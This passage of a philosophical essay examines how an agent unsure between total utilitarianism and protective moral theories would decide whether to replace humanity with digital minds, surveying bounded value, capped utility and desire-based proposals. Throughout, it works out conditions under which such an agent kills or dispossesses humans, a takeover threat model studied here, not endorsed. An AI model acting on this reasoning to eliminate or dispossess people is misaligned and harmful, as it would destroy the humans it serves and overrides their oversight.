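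An agent could be unsure whether to be fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if it handles this uncertainty with expected utility, any credence in recklessness makes it reckless. Suppose it is 99% confident in a timid theory, which limits how much any gamble can matter, and 1% confident in a reckless theory, which sets no such limit. As the prize grows, the reckless theory's stakes eventually become more than 99 times as large as the timid theory's, and the agent then acts as the reckless theory recommends, despite being 99% confident that fanaticism is wrong. The total view can outweigh its rivals by the same reasoning.

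### What the agent knows to be false

*Knowledge-First Decision Theory* deals with the mugger differently. It lets us ignore any possibility we know to be false, even if we still have some credence in it. We know that the mugger has no secret powers, so we can keep our wallets whatever he promises.

Baker accepts that this may work for muggers, but he doesn't think we know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. For all we know, some acts are absolutely forbidden, or the total view is true. We also can't dismiss every amplified theory, since each has the same verdicts and explanations as the original.

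He adds an argument about margins for error. If you glance into a hall of exactly fifty people and judge that there are at least fifty, you are right, but you don't know it, because you might easily have judged the same if there had been forty-nine. Similarly, suppose an amplified theory counts as fanatical if it multiplies the original stakes by at least *k*. If you reject the theory that multiplies them by exactly *k* because it is fanatical, you might easily have rejected one that multiplies them by slightly less, which isn't fanatical. So you don't know, on that basis, that the theory at the boundary is false.

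This shows only that we can't rule out theories close to the boundary. If you see a thousand people in the hall, you can know there are at least fifty. Similarly, we might know that a theory with a million times *k* is false, because anything similar to it would also be fanatical. Baker has shown that we can't exclude every fanatical amplification in this way, but excluding all those far beyond the boundary might be enough.

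The total view is harder to exclude, because it isn't an exaggerated version of a more sensible view. Someone might still claim to know that it is wrong to kill eight billion people to make room for happier minds. Many people would say they are more certain of this than of any principle in decision theory. Anyone who does know it also knows that any theory requiring such killing is false, and can leave total utilitarianism out of the calculation whether *V* is 10²⁰ or 10³⁸. This would protect humans more completely than any other remedy considered here.

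But it protects us only from an agent that has this knowledge. Another agent might think it knows that total utilitarianism is true, exclude every theory that forbids killing, and replace humanity without hedging. An uncertain agent lacks moral knowledge and can't tell by introspection whether its confidence amounts to knowledge.

Baker also says that if defenders of MEC accepted fanaticism, comparing high-stakes theories would become a top priority, and the search for ever larger infinities would lead us from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. We would then have to live by whichever theory won. He thinks this makes MEC less plausible than rivals such as My Favourite Theory, or an imaginary parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain over what to do. These rivals avoid the problem because they don't multiply credences by stakes.

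### How much the agent cares

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks that the trouble comes from an incomplete analogy with ordinary decision theory. That theory is about how to get what one wants, so its values represent the agent's preferences. MEC takes its values directly from moral theories. Makins keeps the averaging but replaces a theory's choiceworthiness with how much the agent would desire an option, all things considered, on the supposition that the theory was true:

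ED(A) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ × *d*(A | Tᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the agent's credence in theory Tᵢ, and *d*(A | Tᵢ) is the strength of its desire for option A supposing Tᵢ is true.

His example is a lottery winner who has 40% credence in an impartial theory and 60% in one that favours her family. On the impartial theory, giving the money to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving it to her family 10. On the family theory, the charity scores 40 and her family 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for her family. But she may not care only about morality. Suppose that, if she imagined the impartial theory to be true, her desire to give to the charity would be only 50, and to her family 30. If her desires on the family theory match its scores, her expected desire is 44 for the charity and 48 for her family, so she gives the money to her family.

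This avoids comparing units of value across theories, because all the numbers measure one person's desires. It can also handle theories that don't supply numbers. The Ten Commandments forbid lying without assigning it a score, but you can still ask yourself how much you would want to lie to a friend about their singing if that commandment were binding.

Richard Bradley has objected that it makes no sense to compare a desire under one supposition with a desire under another. Makins answers that we make such comparisons all the time. For example, someone might want to go to the beach if it is sunny and not at all if it is raining. We can also ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

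A low-credence theory can still decide the matter on Makins's account, but only if the agent's own desires are extreme enough. More moderate desires aren't irrational in the decision-theoretic sense, though Makins grants that they may be a moral failing and that one should be willing to do whatever is right. He also considers the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. His account survives if other concerns can outweigh that motivation. But high-stakes theories dominate again if moral judgement always overrides everything else, as J. L. Mackie thought Plato believed. Makins replies that someone who accepts that view of motivation has little reason to object to this result.

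Under his proposal, the agent would spare humanity if it wouldn't much want to replace us even supposing that it ought to. With 1% credence in the total view, it would replace us only if its desire to do so, supposing that view is true, were more than 99 times as strong as its desire to spare us, supposing the protective theory is true. Few people would have such a strong desire, however many stars there are. But an agent that cared only about morality would desire each option in proportion to its choiceworthiness. Even with *V* at 10²⁰, the ratio for policy C would be 1,000 to 1, so the agent would replace us.

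## Limits on value as a defence, 2023 to 2026

The total view prevails in these calculations because *V* can grow as large as the universe allows. Limiting how much large numbers count would prevent this. A moral theory could include the limit in its account of what is good, so that extra happy minds add less and less value and never take the total past some ceiling. Alternatively, the theories could stay the same, and the agent's rule for choosing when unsure could limit how far any theory's choiceworthiness, however large, affects the decision.

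### A theory with a ceiling

Suppose that using an amount *x* of resources for happy minds has the value

*M* × (1 − e^(−*x*/*k*))

where *M* is the ceiling and *k* is a fixed amount of resources (unrelated to the factor *k* of an amplified theory). The first *k* of resources yields 63% of *M*, the next *k* yields 63% of what remains, and so on. Let *M* be 10¹⁵ lives, and suppose the agent controls 50 times *k*. If it leaves humans the 0.01% in policy C, *x*/*k* falls from 50 to 49.995, and the loss is

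10¹⁵ × (e^(−49.995) − e^(−50)) ≈ 10⁻⁹ lives

or a billionth of one life. Larger shares are also cheap:

| Share left to humans | Value lost on the bounded theory, in lives |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.000000001 |
| 10% | 0.00003 |
| 50% | about 14,000 |
| 90% | about 7 trillion |

An agent might divide its credence between this theory and a protective theory that puts *H*, the loss from humanity's destruction, at 10¹³ lives. It would choose policy C even if it gave the protective theory a probability of only 1 in 10²¹. Under the first theory, "nearly as good" does mean that little is at stake, because the resources that humans keep would have added almost no value.

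The ceiling can be high. Suppose the bounded theory agrees with the total view about small numbers, with each of the first few new lives counting as one. Then *x*/*k* equals *V*/*M*. With *V* at 10³⁸ and a ceiling of 2 × 10³⁶, the loss from keeping the human share is about 2 × 10¹² lives on the bounded theory and 10³⁴ on the total view. The bounded theory's figure is a fifth of *H*, so an evenly divided agent would still share.

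However, this depends on how quickly the curve flattens. The formula *M* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *k*), which has the same shape as the earlier example of a variable-value view, also never exceeds *M*, but it approaches that ceiling much more slowly. With the same ceiling and the same 50 to 1 ratio, leaving humans their share loses about 4 × 10³⁰ lives, and the agent replaces us. A ceiling therefore protects humans only if the agent's resources take it far enough along the curve that the last 0.01% hardly matters.

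### One unbounded theory is enough

An agent that is almost certain of a bounded theory can still choose to replace humanity. Suppose it has 90% credence in the first bounded theory above, 9% in the protective theory and 1% in the ordinary total view, with *V* at 10²⁰. On the total view, leaving humans nothing gains 10¹⁶ lives, or 10¹⁴ after weighting by credence. On the protective theory, it loses 10¹³ lives, or 9 × 10¹¹ after weighting. The bounded theory adds about a billionth of a life to the case for replacement.

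Near its ceiling, a bounded theory behaves like the uniform theories that Ross set aside, which value all options equally. The agent in the example therefore chooses as though it had 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the protective theory. If it became 99.9999% confident in the bounded theory but kept the same 1 to 9 ratio between the other two, it would make the same choice. Becoming more confident in a ceiling helps humanity only if the added credence is drawn from the total view, and makes things worse for humanity if it is drawn from the protective theory.

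The agent would have to give almost no credence to any unbounded theory, and Baker argues that someone who is really unsure about morality can't do that. His main example is a consequentialist theory on which an option's choiceworthiness equals its expected total well-being. Like the total view it builds on, this theory is unbounded. He quotes Bradley Monton's defence of this feature, which is that we can always imagine our decision benefiting more "sweet little orphans", and each added orphan's well-being matters as much as that of the others. Baker agrees that how much a person's well-being matters doesn't depend on who else exists.

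A consequentialist could instead hold that choiceworthiness rises with total well-being but levels off. Baker replies that this is a different theory. The agent may well give it some credence, but that doesn't remove the agent's credence in the original one.

One possible argument for excluding unbounded moral theories starts from individual rationality. Some decision theorists, including Vann McGee, Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, argue that a rational person's utility function must be bounded. Perhaps a moral theory's choiceworthiness function is just the utility function that the theory says it would be fitting to adopt. If both claims are true, no moral theory worth considering is unbounded.

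Baker grants the link between morality and utility for the sake of argument, but disputes the claim that rational utility must be bounded. An agent that takes the total view seriously can't be sure of that claim, because it would rule out the total view. It also seems rationally permissible to value every additional happy day equally and to be risk-neutral about getting them, and anyone who does so has an unbounded utility function. None of this proves that utility can be unbounded. But to keep policy C when *V* is 10³⁸, an agent needs its credence in the total view to be below about 10⁻²¹, and a disputed argument in decision theory can't make it that confident.

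### An argument by trades

So far the bounded theory and the total view have shared a unit, so that a life could count as one on both. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a blog post that he also put on the EA Forum on 10 December, tries to show that unbounded views win with much weaker assumptions about comparison. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that value is bounded, and you can choose one of three deals:

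- **Deal 1:** if value is bounded, you get 50,000 units of it.
- **Deal 2:** if value is unbounded, you get 10 billion units.
- **Deal 3:** if value is unbounded, you get a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value.

He thinks Deal 2 is clearly better than Deal 1, since the chances are equal and it is hard to see why a ceiling on value would affect how much you care about a fixed amount of it. Deal 3 is better than Deal 2, because both yield anything only if value is unbounded, and he assumes that if it is, any chance of infinite value is better than a finite amount. By transitivity, Deal 3 is better than Deal 1.

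He then drops the assumption that you maximize expected value. You might divide your credence equally among four views, which differ on whether value is bounded and whether to ignore very small chances. He argues that 500 billion units on the unbounded view that counts small chances are better than 50,000 on any of the others, and that a tiny chance of infinite value on that view is better still. He concludes that you should mostly act like a fanatic, even if your credence in fanaticism is 1 in 10 billion. He thinks you can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting transitivity or preferring Deal 1 to Deal 2.

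A reader, Michael O'Connor, objected that we judge value and can't count it as we count apples, and that the argument needs one numerical scale for all theories. Bentham's Bulldog replied that it needs only some good on one theory to be clearly better than some good on another. For example, creating 10 trillion happy people if value is unbounded is better than creating 10,000 if it is bounded.

This reply seems right for a bounded and an unbounded theory that assign value to the same things and differ only over large amounts. The preference for Deal 2 is less obvious if 50,000 units is close to the most value possible on the bounded theory. An agent that gave both theories the same distance between their worst and best outcomes would then prefer Deal 1. So the argument depends on rejecting that kind of rescaling, even though it doesn't require an exact exchange rate.

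Bentham's Bulldog doubts that a similar argument could settle disputes between consequentialism and deontology. He couldn't construct one after a few minutes' thought, and he thinks those theories value fundamentally different types of thing. So his argument supports the total view over a version of it with a ceiling on value, but doesn't affect the case for a ban on killing.

### Value that already exists elsewhere

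A ceiling on value may fail to restrain even an agent that is certain of a bounded theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for Forethought that examines how hard it would be for humanity to reach a future at least half as good as the best feasible one. On unbounded views that count all resources equally, it would be very hard. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

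The most natural ceiling on value applies to the whole universe, and a ceiling of that kind does little to make the target easier to hit. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilizations. Anything we add is tiny by comparison. A small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so within the range we can affect, twice the resources produce almost exactly twice the added value.

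An example shows how this makes an agent take long shots. Let the value of a total amount *X* of well-being be *X* ÷ (*X* + 1), which never exceeds 1. The agent can add 1 unit for certain or take a 1% chance of adding 1,000. In an empty universe, the sure unit is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.01, so the agent takes the sure unit. If a million units already exist elsewhere, the gamble is worth almost ten times as much as the sure unit, about the same ratio as if value had no ceiling.

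However, this effect doesn't occur with the exponential formula used earlier, because existing value divides the gain from every option by the same factor. If the value of *X* is 1 − e^(−*X*), the sure unit is worth about 63 times as much as the gamble, no matter what exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument works for the exponential only if *k* is very large compared with anything we could add, in which case the curve is nearly straight over that range regardless of existing value.

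Wilkinson objects that avoiding fanaticism makes rankings depend on events in ancient Egypt. An agent certain of the exponential theory can rank its gambles without knowing anything about the Egyptians, but an agent that also has some credence in a protective theory may not be able to. If the second agent counts the first life in an otherwise empty universe as one unit, every happy Egyptian reduces what is at stake on the bounded theory without changing *H*.

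The agent could instead count one life added *now* as one unit on both the bounded theory and the total view. If background value has made the bounded theory's curve nearly straight, the resources in the human share are then worth nearly the full *sV*, and the bounded theory supports replacement almost as strongly as the total view does. If the agent sets its unit by the first life in an empty universe, the ceiling does not protect humanity either, because the bounded theory's stakes may be so small that the choice depends on the agent's credence in other theories.

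### Limiting the difference we make

One way around this is to apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes and ignore the rest of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that such views face major problems, including violations of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some. A view that limits only our contribution can reject the dominant option because it evaluates what we add rather than how good the world is.

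These views also have to combine good and bad things. Suppose one future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another contains 5 units of good and no bad. A view with *joint* aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the curve, so it compares 9 units with 5 and prefers the first future. A view with *separate* aggregation applies the curve to the good and the bad independently. If the first 5 units of good have nearly reached the ceiling, the next 5 add very little, but the single unit of bad may still count almost in full, so the second future can be better.

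Keeping humans loses much more value under separate aggregation. Suppose the theory with a ceiling of 10¹⁵ lives also has an equally distant floor for bad things, the digital minds have no bad experiences, and 1% of the resources that humans use goes towards lives that are as bad as the others are good. Leaving humans 0.01% of everything then reduces total value by the equivalent of about 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, instead of a billionth of one life. Leaving them half reduces it by about 2 × 10¹⁴ lives, which is more than *H*. This is because so much good already exists that the good humans would do adds almost nothing, while their misery still counts heavily because it is far from its limit.

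Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation the more natural method, and they think badness may have no limit, since one could always double a dystopia. They conclude that anyone holding such a view would be obsessively concerned with removing even tiny quantities of bad. An agent that held it and had power over us could eliminate us for that reason.

Joint aggregation is more tolerant, but it makes value jump suddenly. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, adding one wonderful civilization around a single star can take the world from no better than extinction to nearly the best possible. If value has a ceiling but either no floor or a very low one, a slight risk of an enormous dystopia can outweigh a large chance of a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that these views may favour extinction. An agent that held one might kill us just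 because we could one day misuse the billion stars that policy C would give us.

### Whether the size of the universe should matter

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of an agent who is unsure whether value is bounded. She divides her credence equally among an unbounded utilitarian view, one with a ceiling and a floor on value, and one with only a ceiling. She is evaluating a "common-sense utopia" in which about a hundred billion very happy people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond. If extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1 on every view, this utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the other two. Its average score is about 0.53, so a guarantee of this utopia is as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise.

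This scale would protect humans very well, because the 0.01% that policy C leaves to them counts for almost nothing on the total view. Range normalization protected them for the same reason while policy A was available.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the scale because it depends on how big the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, anyone who learned this would have to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in a choice with effects of a known size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that unbounded views should become irrelevant because there turns out to be more to gain.

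They prefer to look for what each pair of views has in common. The unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling assign the same values to bad things, so one can match them on those values. The two bounded views have the same ceiling, so one can match the distance from zero to that ceiling. Linking these comparisons puts all three views on one scale, where the unbounded view has the highest stakes. Variance normalization, which they also find fairly plausible, also gives the unbounded view more influence over what counts as a very good outcome.

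The method used to compare views can reverse a decision. Suppose a safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of the best future and 5% of extinction, while an ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 makes the safe option far better. Matching the views in pairs makes the ambitious option far better. Variance normalization slightly favours the safe option. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe these comparisons as thorny and don't draw a strong conclusion, but they think that unbounded views should have more influence when every option is better than extinction.

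Wei Dai, a writer on LessWrong, had argued in 2014 that learning the size of the universe could weaken the total view. His argument involves a limit on the available resources rather than on the value of using them. He imagines Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. Neither knows whether the universe can support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or a vastly larger number. Tom would promise to give Eve his $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, in return for $100,000 from her if it turns out to be large, because nearly everything he cares about depends on the universe being large.

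Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) summarizes an argument in which moral theories bargain in an imaginary parliament. The total view would have traded its votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Current cosmology suggests that our universe is a small one, so the theories that give little weight to unused stars should now be in control. Dai takes this partly as a reason to doubt the parliament model, and adds that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument.

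MEC doesn't have this result, because it involves no bargaining between theories. The agent adds up the stakes in the universe it turns out to inhabit, and 10³⁸ lives are still very large stakes. The small size of our universe also may not cap the total view's stakes. Dai suggests that we might be in a simulation inside a much richer universe, and might escape into it or influence it. He isn't sure whether taking this seriously is a form of Pascal's mugging, and he recommends only that we get into a position to find out. But if an agent following MEC gives the idea any credence, the physical limits of our universe no longer limit *V*.

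### A ceiling on the agent's utility

Since the agent can't make every theory bounded, it could put the limit in its own decision rule. Baker considers a rule that converts each theory's choiceworthiness scores into utilities before averaging them. His example of a conversion is

*U*(*x*) = 100 × tanh(*x*/100)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. Small scores hardly change, and no score can count for more than 100 or less than −100. The agent doesn't think that large amounts of value matter less. It is averse to risk when pursuing them, and the curve represents that aversion.

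Baker applies this to an agent with credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one:

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Option 2 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

Under MEC, the agent chooses the second option despite being almost certain that the first is better. Under the capped rule, the million counts as only 100, which adds a thousandth of a point after weighting, so the agent chooses the first. It would still do so if the fanatical theory's score were infinite. Baker considers capping scores a plausible response to fanaticism, though MacAskill and colleagues are sceptical of bounded functions in general.

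To apply the rule to humanity, replace both hundreds in the formula with a ceiling *L*, measured in lives. As in the earlier calculation with risk weighting, let policy C score zero on both theories, so that replacing us scores *sV* on the total view and −*H* on the protective one. With *H* at 10¹³, the credence in the total view above which the agent leaves us nothing is:

| Ceiling *L* | *V* = 10²⁰ | *V* = 10³⁸ |
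|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 10¹³ | 43% | 43% |
| 10¹⁵ | about 1% | about 1% |
| 10²⁰ | about 0.1% | about 10⁻⁷ |

With a low ceiling, the size of the universe no longer matters, and an agent with 1% credence in the total view does not replace humans. But the curve also has a floor, so killing eight billion people can't count for more than *L* either. When the ceiling is very low, both theories reach their limits and the agent follows the one it finds more likely, as under My Favourite Theory.

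Baker objects that a ceiling removes real differences between large stakes. Suppose an agent has 49% credence in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 51% in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. It seems clear that the agent should choose the first option, whose expected advantage is 49,000 against 5,100. But the tanh function reduces both the 100,000 and the 10,000 to 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49. A higher ceiling would fix this case, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers.

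The zero point makes no difference under MEC but matters a great deal here. Suppose the total view's zero is an empty universe. With *V* at 10²⁰, policies B and C score about 10²⁰ each, and a ceiling of 10¹⁵ makes them practically equal. The protective theory then determines the choice even at a minute credence, and humans keep their share. However, the total view's capped score would also barely change if we took 99.9% of the resources, since the remaining 10¹⁷ lives would still be far above the ceiling. Anyone who gives the total view much credence will find that hard to accept. It also isn't obvious that an empty universe should score zero if the scores measure the strength of the agent's reasons.

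### Doubt about the ceiling

Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure how averse to be to risk in moral matters, if at all. Baker argues that the original problem then recurs at a higher level, much as Beckstead and Thomas found for an agent unsure whether to be reckless. The agent must then choose between MEC and the capped rule, which differ on how much is at stake.

In his example, MEC favours the second option by 15 to 10, and the capped rule favours the first by 9.97 to 5. If the agent averages these scores, weighted by its credence in each rule, it needs about 50% credence in MEC to choose the second option. If the fanatical theory's score is a billion instead of a million, MEC favours the second option by almost 10,000, the capped rule's scores barely change, and a credence in MEC of about 1 in 2,000 is enough. If the score is infinite, any credence above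 zero is enough. Uncertainty about how high the cap should be has a similar effect, because the versions of the rule with the highest caps have the largest stakes.

Baker doesn't claim that the agent should average like this. He points out that there is no accepted theory yet of how to choose between theories of moral uncertainty, so nothing practical follows from the numbers. A defender of the capped rule must tell the agent to ignore MEC even when, according to MEC, infinitely more is at stake. That requires an argument other than the usual one for MEC, which is that we should respond to the stakes on theories we doubt.

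One could argue that no higher-order norm governs how an agent should handle doubt about theories of rational choice. On the view Baker calls hard externalism about decision theory, an agent ought to follow the correct theory whether or not it believes it. If the correct theory includes a ceiling, an agent that is unsure about ceilings ought to apply one anyway. Tarsney gave a similar answer to the worry that a convinced nihilist would reject his rule for setting nihilism aside.

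According to Baker, the defence would have to establish that the "ought" of moral uncertainty is a matter of practical rationality, that the same decision theory applies to moral and factual doubt, that this theory is not fanatical, and that hard externalism is true of decision theory but false of morality. If hard externalism were also true of morality, the agent should just do whatever the true moral theory requires and would have no reason to hedge. But it is awkward to treat the two differently, because Baker thinks the reasons for taking moral uncertainty seriously are equally good reasons for taking uncertainty about decision theory seriously.

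Sophie would then face a new version of her difficulty with the chicken. She might not know whether her reluctance to act on a one-in-a-million theory comes from a moral view or a view about risk, and she would have to find out before she knew whether to hedge. Baker leaves the defence to future research. Even if it succeeds, it only establishes what the agent ought to do. An agent that mistakenly followed MEC would be irrational to replace us, but its own reasoning would not reveal the mistake.
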